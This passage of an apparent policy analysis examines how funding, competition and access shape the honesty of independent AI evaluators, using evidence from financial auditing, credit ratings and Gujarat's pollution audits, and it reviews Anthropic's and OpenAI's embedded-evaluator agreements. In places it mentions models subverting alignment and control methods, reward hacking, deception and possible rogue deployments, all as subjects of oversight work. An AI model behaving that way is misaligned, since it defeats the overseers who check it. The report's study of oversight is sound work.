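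Let R be the future profit from each client, n the number of clients, d the probability that somebody discovers the hidden fault, and s the share of the other clients who would then leave. If the client is certain to leave after an honest report, honesty costs the auditor R. Hiding the fault costs it, on average:

d × s × (n − 1) × R

If d is 10% and s is 50%, to take illustrative values, an auditor loses less money by being honest only if it has more than 21 clients. An auditor with five clients would lose R by being honest but only a fifth of R, on average, by hiding the fault. For an auditor with 101 clients, hiding the fault would cost 5R on average.

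Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much as they gain experience with a client. They also found the link between an auditor's size and its ability to discover faults very vague, and called the early tests of whether large firms did better audits "suggestive but inconclusive". The calculation also treats the firm as one person, but a partner whose income depends on a single large client may want to keep that client even if the firm as a whole would be safer without it.

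A large AI evaluator gets little of the protection that DeAngelo described, mainly because there are few leading developers. METR lists five companies with which it has piloted risk assessments (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon). An evaluator with 500 staff would have hardly any more clients of this importance than one with 35. With five equally valuable clients, the fear of losing the other four makes honesty about one worthwhile only if the probability of discovery (d) times the share of the others that would then leave (s) is above 25%. If half would leave, for example, discovery must be more than 50% likely. It is also unclear whether a developer would drop an evaluator for being too kind to a competitor. A large evaluator may still be more honest for other reasons, such as having many donors.

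### What happened at the large audit firms

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world when it approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron. Andersen collapsed in 2002. DeAngelo was right that a disgraced auditor could lose its other clients, but fear of that loss had not stopped Andersen from approving Enron's accounts.

The collapse left four very large firms. If a regulator closed one of them, many big companies would have only three to choose from, or fewer if one of the three already sold them services that a company's auditor is barred from providing. A regulator may therefore hesitate to impose a penalty that could destroy a firm. If auditors expect this, they have less to lose by cheating. In the example above, lowering s from 50% to 10% raises the number of clients needed to make honesty worthwhile from 21 to 101.

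Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) examined 533 cases in which companies had published false accounts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the auditor in 93 of them, or 17%, and was significantly less likely to charge one of the largest audit firms. This is consistent with a regulator protecting firms it cannot do without, but the largest firms may also have done better audits, and an auditor is not always to blame when a client lies.

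It is also hard to tell how good audits are overall. The American audit regulator found deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected, a rate its chair called "unacceptably high". But Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The State of Audit Quality* that auditors' opinions were highly accurate. They estimated that the market value lost around the disclosure of serious errors was about 0.025% of the average value of the market in a year.

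The two findings are consistent, because an auditor can do poor work on accounts that happen to be correct. If 97% of companies had accurate accounts, an auditor who approved all of them without looking would be right 97% of the time. Similarly, an AI evaluator that declared every model safe could have an excellent record for years. Overseers therefore need to inspect how evaluators work as well as count their mistakes.

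### When auditors compete for fewer clients

US nonprofits that spend more than a set amount of federal grant money in a year must hire an auditor to check how they use it. In 2015, the government raised that amount from $500,000 to $750,000, which exempted about 10% of them. Hajda, Kalmenovitz and Xu (2024) used this change in *Contagious Deregulation* to study how auditors behave when they lose business.

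The study compared auditors who had clients below the new threshold with similar auditors who did not. The affected auditors lost between 1.6 and 1.9 clients on average, in a market where the average auditor had 3.8. They then issued up to 41% fewer negative opinions to their remaining clients, and their harshest opinions, for severe failures to follow the rules, fell by 84%. The comparison included the same clients before and after the change, so a shift towards better-run nonprofits does not easily explain the result.

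The auditors had good reason to fear losing more business, because a client that received a negative opinion and kept its large grants was 11.2% more likely to hire a different auditor. In a mathematical model that Hajda and colleagues fitted to the data, large auditors switched more freely from positive to negative opinions, which supports DeAngelo's view of size. In a simulation using the model, removing the auditor's recurring costs of giving a negative opinion, including the risk of losing the client, raised the chance of one from 8.2% to 19.1%. Because this result is simulated and comes from a working paper, it is much less certain than the fall in negative opinions.

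This is one of the more worrying results for AI evaluation, where a few dozen organisations want access to a handful of leading developers. A funder who creates ten new evaluators without creating new demand for them may make all of them more anxious to please clients. The ratio of evaluators to clients probably matters more than the number of evaluators.

### What a third rating agency did to bond ratings

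Credit rating agencies judge how likely companies are to repay their debts. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this work for a long time, and politicians and regulators often called for more competition. Companies pay for most of their own ratings and prefer high ones, which let them borrow more cheaply.

A third agency, Fitch, grew quickly after a merger in 1997. Its share of bond ratings in a typical industry rose from less than a tenth that year to about a third by 2007. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) compared how the two older agencies' ratings changed in industries where Fitch had gained a lot of business and in those where it had gained less.

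The older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with about one company in five moving up one step on the rating scale, or one in nine after more detailed adjustments for differences between companies. Ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded and much less useful for predicting default. Companies with poor ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with good ratings where Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was large.

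Becker and Milbourn think competition caused these results by reducing the future profits that the agencies could expect from a good reputation, which gave them less reason to protect it. They do not think the cause was ratings shopping, in which a company asks several agencies for a rating and publishes the highest, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated almost all American corporate bonds whether or not the company paid. An AI developer has more freedom to shop, because outsiders cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Competition could therefore do more harm in AI evaluation than in corporate bond ratings.

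Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Becker and Milbourn tested for this in several ways, and *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the question with its own controls. The evidence that ratings rose alongside competition is stronger than the evidence that competition caused the rise.

Competition does not always have this effect. Becker and Milbourn mention research in which the quality of ratings of insurance companies improved when a second agency entered a market that had only one. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that competition weakened any tendency to inflate ratings of government debt. Competition also seems to help among analysts who recommend shares. Investors who use the recommendations pay these analysts indirectly, and the analysts' short-term predictions soon prove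 right or wrong, whereas ratings of long-term bonds can take ten or twenty years to test.

How quickly an AI evaluator's mistakes are discovered depends on the flaw it missed. If it misses an easy jailbreak, the public may find it within days of the model's release, so a careless evaluator could quickly lose its reputation. But people may never find out that an evaluator missed a model's willingness to sabotage its developer in rare circumstances. Competition is therefore more likely to improve jailbreak testing than work on rare dangers, even though missing a rare danger could do more harm.

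### The Gujarat experiment

Funders may be able to get the benefits of several evaluators without this pressure to be lenient if the companies being tested do not choose or pay the evaluators. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories have had to hire private auditors since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator.

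The rules required auditors to hold a certificate, limited each team to 15 factories a year, and barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories reported paying only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 for a textile factory, the most common kind, so many auditors were probably inventing some of their measurements.

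Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They studied 473 factories and chose about half of them at random for four changes:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and usually leave a small profit.
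- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the measurements, typically about ten days later and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose measurements were closer to those of the colleges earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory to be within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The changes reduced these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

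The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories improved. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to fear from an honest report.

Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each change contributed, because every chosen factory received all of them. They think each change depended on the others. Without the repeat checks, a factory could have bribed its auditor. Without random assignment, auditors would still have won clients by being known as lenient. Without a high enough fee, auditors could not have afforded to take the measurements.

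The experiment is strong evidence that payment and selection can change what auditors report, but the same system might not work as well for AI evaluation. A chemist can measure the same pollutant twice at the same outlet, and two evaluators can easily repeat a jailbreak if the developer keeps the same version of the model available. But they may reasonably disagree about whether a model would misuse power in a real situation. Paying them for agreement could then encourage them to use the same methods and so miss the same problems.

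Evaluators also write fewer reports than pollution auditors. If checkers repeat 20% of assessments at random, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of being checked on at least one of them, compared with 36% for an evaluator who falsifies two. To reach 89% with two reports, the checkers would have to repeat about two-thirds of all assessments, which would be expensive. Perhaps most importantly, Gujarat had a regulator that punished polluters. Honest reports about AI models will change developers' behaviour less if developers that fail face no penalty.

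### Who pays AI evaluators

METR's funding is very different from the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, where companies paid their own auditors. METR refuses money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters and has a small contract with the European AI Office. Public funding is a useful alternative to company money, but it also means that METR and the institute, which otherwise look like separate checks on developers, share some funding.

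Apollo Research was initially funded by grants. A critical essay, *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping*, says Apollo's early money came from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that had also supported OpenAI. Apollo's change to a public benefit corporation makes it easier to raise money from investors, who may press it harder to earn fees. Vals AI is already a for-profit company with investors to satisfy.

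Accenture's work inside Anthropic is closest to the old system in Gujarat, since Anthropic chose the evaluator and pays it directly. NPR reports that Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies, so an unfavourable report could endanger that relationship as well as the evaluation fee. Anthropic acknowledged that the field has no settled funding system. In a statement quoted by CNBC, it said that in the long term money should come from "pooled or government sources", much like the central fund in Gujarat.

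Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report. A central fund would remove some of this risk, but only if the developer could not choose who received the money.

### Dependence on access

An evaluator that takes no fee can still need a developer's goodwill. According to NPR, METR disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to keep a "cordial relationship" with those companies. OpenAI's free computing for the Hugging Face investigation was not income, but METR could not have done the same work without it.

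Developers also control how much time evaluators have. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks this happens because the companies have "all the bargaining power". An evaluator that refuses a short test loses its chance to find anything, but if it accepts, the developer can tell the public that outsiders tested the model.

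Personal ties are harder to remove. METR disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people involved in one assessment had close personal relationships with company employees. It now has a conflict-of-interest policy for weighing possible bias against the skills it needs. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety as well as AI, told NPR that people with enough expertise have probably met in earlier jobs.

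Evaluators' access also depends on what a developer's employees feel able to tell them. OpenAI fired three employees around the start of October 2026 for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will probably tell evaluators less, and changing how evaluators are funded can't fix that.

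### Would more evaluation teams help?

People who work on AI safety have debated on internet forums whether competition makes evaluators less strict. Those who fear a race to the bottom expect developers to prefer lenient evaluators, especially if a law requires a certificate but lets developers choose who issues it. Others reply that a monopoly evaluator would be neither desirable nor realistic, and that competing teams may invent better tests. Some expect developers to want strict testing anyway, because a dangerous failure after release could seriously harm their business.

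These views partly depend on what developers are buying. Developers will look for a skilled evaluator if they want to find flaws before criminals do, but a quick and cheap one if they only need a certificate. The same company may want strict testing for jailbreaks, which could soon embarrass it, and lenient testing for remote dangers that might delay a release.

One suggestion is to pay evaluators more like insurers. The developer would pay a fee, and the evaluator would pay back a much larger sum if it missed a serious fault. Suppose this penalty is $10 million, and another $0.5 million of testing would lower the chance of missing a serious fault from 20% to 10%. The evaluator's expected penalty would fall from $2 million to $1 million, so it would gain $0.5 million by doing the extra testing. Without a penalty, the extra work would only reduce its profit.

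But even after the extra testing, the expected penalty would use up the whole fee, so the evaluator would have to charge more. An organisation with $2 million in the bank could not pay a $10 million penalty, so the system would favour large evaluators or small ones with insurance. An evaluator that discovered its own mistake after a release would have a strong reason to keep quiet. The penalty would have to be smaller than the developer's own loss from the fault, or the developer might profit from a failure. And no payment could compensate for a catastrophe that killed many people, so the method suits ordinary faults best.

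Another suggestion is to test evaluators by including models with deliberately planted faults among those they assess. If an evaluator approved a faulty model, its overseer would know without waiting for an accident. This is similar to the repeat checks in Gujarat. The tests could be expensive, although adding a fault to an existing model would be much cheaper than training a new one. Evaluators might also guess which model was the real one, because news of a major new model spreads quickly in a small field. A model with a dangerous fault would need tight security, since somebody might steal it or release it accidentally.

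### Do evaluators serve the companies they test?

*How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping* argues, more radically, that evaluation achieves little unless a law stops companies from releasing models that fail. It also argues that evaluators reverse the burden of proof, because they let companies continue until somebody shows that a model is dangerous, when companies should have to show that their work is safe. The essay is not a neutral assessment, since its author advises ControlAI, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, and suggests that funders support ControlAI instead.

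The essay also disputes that evaluators are independent. Several leaders of METR and the AI Security Institute used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The essay quotes METR's chief executive as saying in an interview that METR's work up to then had not provided meaningful oversight, partly because confidentiality agreements limited whom it could warn. According to the essay, insiders at evaluation organisations feared losing access if they criticised developers publicly. This is the essay's most serious claim, but readers cannot check it because the insiders are anonymous.

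Some readers agreed with much of this, but others raised good objections. Several laws on AI already existed, and one reader thought evaluators had helped get them passed. Others argued that a government can require testing more easily once organisations know how to do it, just as American drug regulation grew in stages before companies had to prove their products were safe and effective. Financial regulators also hire people from the banks they supervise because expertise is rare. The same reader wanted critics to judge evaluators by their decisions, not by their past employers or housemates.

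The evidence of what evaluators do is mixed. METR publicly concluded that AI agents at the leading companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, a finding those companies had little reason to welcome. OpenAI fixed flaws in ChatGPT Agent that the British and American institutes had found. These cases count against the claim that evaluators only help companies with their public relations. However, they do not show what evaluators have left out, and a developer can accept criticism of details and still decide for itself whether to release the model.

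One reader suggested creating a competent evaluator with no connection to the social circle around the AI companies. It would probably make more mistakes at first, but its staff would be at less risk of offending friends and future employers. This is a better reason to add an evaluator than just increasing the number of them.

### What laws and pledges ask for

Governments and companies are now creating demand for outside assessment faster than they are deciding who should pay for it.

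| Measure | What it provides for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits | Audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | A framework for independent verification organisations | Signed in September 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | A state registry of AI auditors | Signed in September 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluation of the most serious risks, with exceptions | Voluntary |
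| White House accord | Work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | A federal role for independent verification organisations | Bill introduced in July 2026 |

NPR reported around the time of the White House accord that no law yet required outside evaluation. Developers can voluntarily use the EU's code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The version published in 2025 excuses developers from outside evaluation if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. A shortage of evaluators could therefore weaken the code even if every developer followed it.

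Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on AI companies for revenue might start "rubber-stamping" their products. Fathom's idea is for a government to license independent verification organisations to test whether AI companies meet certain safety criteria. Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress. OpenAI has said it supports the part of the bill on these organisations, but in October 2026 the federal government's role was still unclear.

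Licensing would keep out incompetent evaluators, but it wouldn't guarantee honesty, since Gujarat's auditors were licensed too. If developers could choose among the licensed organisations and pay them directly, the lenient ones would still have an advantage. Lawmakers who want honest reports should therefore give as much attention to who selects and pays the evaluator as to who qualifies for a licence.

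### Whether there are enough evaluators

A calculation with invented numbers gives a rough idea of the demand for testers. Suppose eight developers each release four important models a year, and each model needs three testers in each of four subjects. If testing takes 20 business days, which the AEF-1 standard says is often necessary, the 32 models need 7,680 person-days. At 220 working days a year, that is about 35 full-time testers. If preparation and reporting take as long as the tests, the number doubles to about 70. Annual audits of the eight developers, at 300 person-days each, would bring it to about 80.

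The UK's AI Security Institute alone has more than 100 technical staff, but it works for the British government and cannot spend all its time on audits for Illinois. Its staff and METR's also do research. If all eight developers released a model in the same month, they would need 96 testers just to run the tests. Requiring two independent evaluators for each model would double that number.

Conflicts of interest further reduce the supply of evaluators. Six organisations might be able to assess a model, but if two sell other services to its developer and another is already busy, only three remain. Large companies face the same problem when choosing among the four big audit firms, and it would be worse for specialised work in biology or cybersecurity.

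When evaluators are scarce and have more work than they can handle, they should find it easier to refuse bad terms or publish an unwelcome result, since grant auditors became more lenient when they had fewer clients to compete for. Evaluators will have this freedom only if the law requires developers to use an outside evaluator. Under a voluntary pledge, a developer that dislikes the available evaluators can wait or give the work to its own staff.

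Freedman expects an "influx of capital" into the field, which should eventually bring in more evaluators, some of which may compete by offering cheap audits. In Gujarat, auditors charged less than it cost to take the measurements, so the regulator could have recognised the problem from the price alone. AI regulators could check for this by requiring evaluators to disclose their fees and staff time. At an illustrative $1,000 a day, the 143 person-days in Ofcom's chatbot exercise would cost $143,000. An evaluator that offers the same work for $30,000 may have good software or reuse earlier tests, but a regulator should ask to see what it did.

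## Mixed arrangements in use

Large and small evaluation organisations already work together in several ways. A small outside team can work inside a developer, using the developer's computers and security. A government body can carry out the most sensitive tests itself and hire specialists for others. National institutes can also split the testing of a single model. The newest schemes put evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, whose chief executives promised in September 2026 to let them in.

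### METR's team at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the pledge in full. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models during training as well as afterwards. (Alignment means how far a model does what its developers intended.)

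Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that a METR team had started work. The team has six people, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment.

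The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when they matter enough.

This arrangement spares METR some of the fixed costs that make small evaluators expensive. Anthropic provides the secure premises and computers, and the team can read the company's existing results instead of repeating every test. However, METR has to keep the team's work from its other researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects, so it cannot easily lend the team an extra person for a busy week. A separate team of six at each of five developers would need 30 people, but METR's website lists only 25 technical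 staff.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in a few narrow categories, and METR can tell the public if it thinks a redaction goes too far. The two sides had to negotiate these terms. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers published and that, according to a person familiar with the talks, Anthropic had recently become more open.

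Other evaluators get less from Anthropic, which is setting up three levels of access:

- At the lowest level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish.
- At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.
- At the highest level, where METR is alone, they have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

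SecureBio is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and freedom to publish. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is also at an early stage, and Anthropic is talking to several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

The levels let a developer try out a small organisation before trusting it with more secrets. They also mean the specialists in biological weapons currently need permission to report what they find. There are good reasons to keep the details of such weapons private, but Anthropic could redact them, as it does with METR.

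In a separate review published on 5 November, METR used about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees to study how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. It concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

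In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company had redacted a lot and made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help competitors go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a fair reason to withhold the causes from the public, but a weaker one to withhold them from a second evaluator, who could check METR's estimate under the same promise of secrecy.

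### OpenAI's four agreements

According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, the company divided the work among four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models as they run.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person Apollo team that will work within OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods that developers use to align and control them. It will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened when OpenAI used the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

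METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a study of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on the study's scope.

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its team will spend six weeks on site assessing how well the tests used by OpenAI's staff capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. The two organisations plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027.

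Goodfire's job is the least like an audit. It will watch training runs and help debug them, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

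The table compares the terms that the companies and evaluators have announced.

| Evaluator | People and time | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 6 people; ongoing | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of risk assessment staff | No veto; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Missing | One chapter of a risk report | Narrow | Needs approval |
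| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 people; 4 months | Subversion of controls | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Missing | Misaligned behaviour in one training run | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and of monitoring | Missing |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Team size missing; 6 weeks | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and staff | Public findings, but not on models used only internally |
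| Goodfire at OpenAI | Missing | Training runs and model internals | Internal models and systems | Will publish some of what it learns |

Anthropic has given one team a broad view of the company, while OpenAI has given each of several teams a narrow view. OpenAI's approach brings in more kinds of expertise, and a mistake by one evaluator would not spoil the others' work. But the evaluators study different questions and see different material, so if one of them, such as Apollo, misses something in its area, the others will probably not find it. Their findings will also overlap too little for anyone to estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered.

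The time available is also fairly short. Six people working for four months, at 21 working days a month, have about 500 person-days. Divided equally among Apollo's four questions, that is about 125 each, slightly less than the 143 Ofcom estimated for testing one chatbot for a single kind of harm. Apollo has already done research with OpenAI on the same subject, so it should need less preparation.

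### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-like access. Many researchers think the November agreements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, raised several of their objections in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that the evaluators' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the Slack messages in which OpenAI's staff discuss their work.

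OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo can speak to freely. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would probably discourage an employee who wants to report a problem quietly, especially since OpenAI had recently fired three people over its rules on sensitive information. Von Arx argues that interviews help evaluators because employees can tell them what they are missing.

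Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the agreement. It gives readers some protection, because they can learn that information is missing. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

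Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside teams, and that it offers different evaluators very different terms. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the evaluators and OpenAI had themselves announced most of the restrictions the article criticises. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted evaluators, ideally, to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

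The three researchers OpenAI fired also saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised more. thezvi adds that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list.

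OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to talk to employees not on the approved list and can use a set process to get statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

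OpenAI's replies are a reasonable defence of a trial, but they do not answer the complaint about the pledge. Most people would not call a six-week visit with an approved list of contacts employee-like access. Even so, thezvi thinks OpenAI chose four good partners and is glad the work is happening, since nobody forced the company to arrange it. OpenAI presents the work as part of its commitments under the White House accord, whose terms are looser than Altman's promise.

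Gyges criticised Anthropic's scheme a month before it began, writing that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff and would have no authority that Anthropic could not take away. The terms announced in October address part of this criticism, because Anthropic has no right to veto METR's reports and so cannot easily suppress them. But Anthropic chose METR and appears able to end the arrangement. If it did, METR could complain publicly but could not make Anthropic restore its access.

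### Can six people cover a laboratory?

In three-week placements, one or two people have found new weaknesses in developers' monitoring, so a team of six can certainly find some. The objection is that it would miss too much. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab."

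Krell argues that evaluators with access like an employee's would have as much to read as an employee. The team would receive internal risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results while trying to design its own tests, and would spend most of its time keeping up with the reading. He has seen the same problem in security audits of large companies, where two auditors find real problems in the areas they reach but can say little about the rest. He wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

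An illustrative calculation supports him. Suppose each of 3,000 employees writes 200 words a day that might matter to an evaluator. At 250 words a minute, reading those 600,000 words would take 40 hours, which is less than the 48 hours that six people have in an eight-hour day. AI systems could read most of it for them, but the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that such systems leave out important details.

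John Strand, who owns another security firm, was much more positive and called the scheme "exactly the type of oversight" that people had been asking for. The two men do not really contradict each other, since Krell also prefers six people to none. Anthropic partly addresses the coverage problem by bringing in other organisations for narrower subjects, so METR's six people do not have to judge a biology test as well as a monitoring system.

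### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

Anthropic defends its scheme by comparing it to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks because outsiders know too little about the risks. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect, and Krell thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and procedures developed over decades. Staffing numbers from banks and nuclear plants give a rough way to judge who is right.

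The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long kept at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. These inspectors work there full time, watch daily operations and can go almost anywhere on the site. Specialists from the regulator's regional offices visit to inspect particular systems. A resident normally stays no more than seven years at one plant, which limits how friendly they can become with its managers. A typical plant has 500 to 800 permanent employees, so there is about one resident inspector for every 250 to 400 of them.

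Bank examiners form much larger teams but work in much larger organisations. In May 2012 the New York Times reported that about 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank regulator, worked inside JPMorgan Chase. The bank then had about 260,000 employees, so there was one examiner for about every 2,400 employees. Most employees worked in branches, call centres and other places where they could not have endangered the whole bank. Assuming, only for this comparison, that one in ten did work that could, there was one examiner for about every 240 of those employees.

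*Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) gives Anthropic's headcount as 3,000. The next table applies the same ratios to a developer of that size and one twice as large. It assumes that all employees count equally and that evaluators work full-time.

| Basis | Employees per inspector | Evaluators for 3,000 employees | Evaluators for 6,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant with 800 employees | 400 | 8 | 15 |
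| Nuclear plant with 500 employees | 250 | 12 | 24 |
| JPMorgan Chase in 2012, all employees | About 2,400 | 1 | 3 |
| JPMorgan Chase in 2012, one employee in ten | About 240 | 13 | 25 |

Six evaluators for Anthropic's 3,000 employees is one for every 500, a little below the nuclear ratio and well above the simplest bank ratio. Banks have far more examiners, as Krell says, but they also have far more to examine. The Anthropic headcount dates from December 2025, and the company is growing quickly, so it may have many more employees now. At 6,000 employees, six evaluators would be fewer than half the number the nuclear ratio implies.

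The number of employees is also a poor measure of how much there is to inspect at an AI developer, where AI agents do a growing part of the work. A nuclear plant changes slowly, so an inspector who learned its systems last year still understands most of them, whereas a developer may train a new model and change its safeguards within months. Both differences suggest that an evaluation team should be larger than the ratios imply.

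Resident inspectors can also call on a large regulator with many specialists, detailed rules and legal powers. METR had about 35 staff in mid-2026. Embedding ten evaluators at each of five developers would take 50 people, more than METR's whole workforce, and each team would still lack a regulator's support.

A large team can also be in the wrong place. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its chief investment office in London. The two regulators had more than 100 people inside the bank, but they were of little use against this danger because, the New York Times reported, no examiners were stationed in that unit. METR's freedom to choose what to examine inside Anthropic may therefore matter as much as the size of its team. At OpenAI, METR can make that choice only within one training run.

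### A public body with outside specialists

Developers can withdraw access from an evaluator they have invited more easily than they can refuse a public body with legal powers. Governments are therefore well suited to a central role in safety testing, although they cannot hire every specialist they need.

*Public vs Private Bodies: Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations and Audits?* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing systems from other industries to decide which work the state should do itself. It recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially white-box and grey-box tests, in which evaluators see all or some of a model's internal workings. A private market under public supervision could handle black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, and audits of a company's management and security.

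The main reasons given for having the state run the deeper tests are that advanced AI could cause very serious harm, that the tests involve sensitive information, and that outsiders find it expensive to check a developer's claims. Management and security audits are already well established in other industries, so private firms know how to do them.

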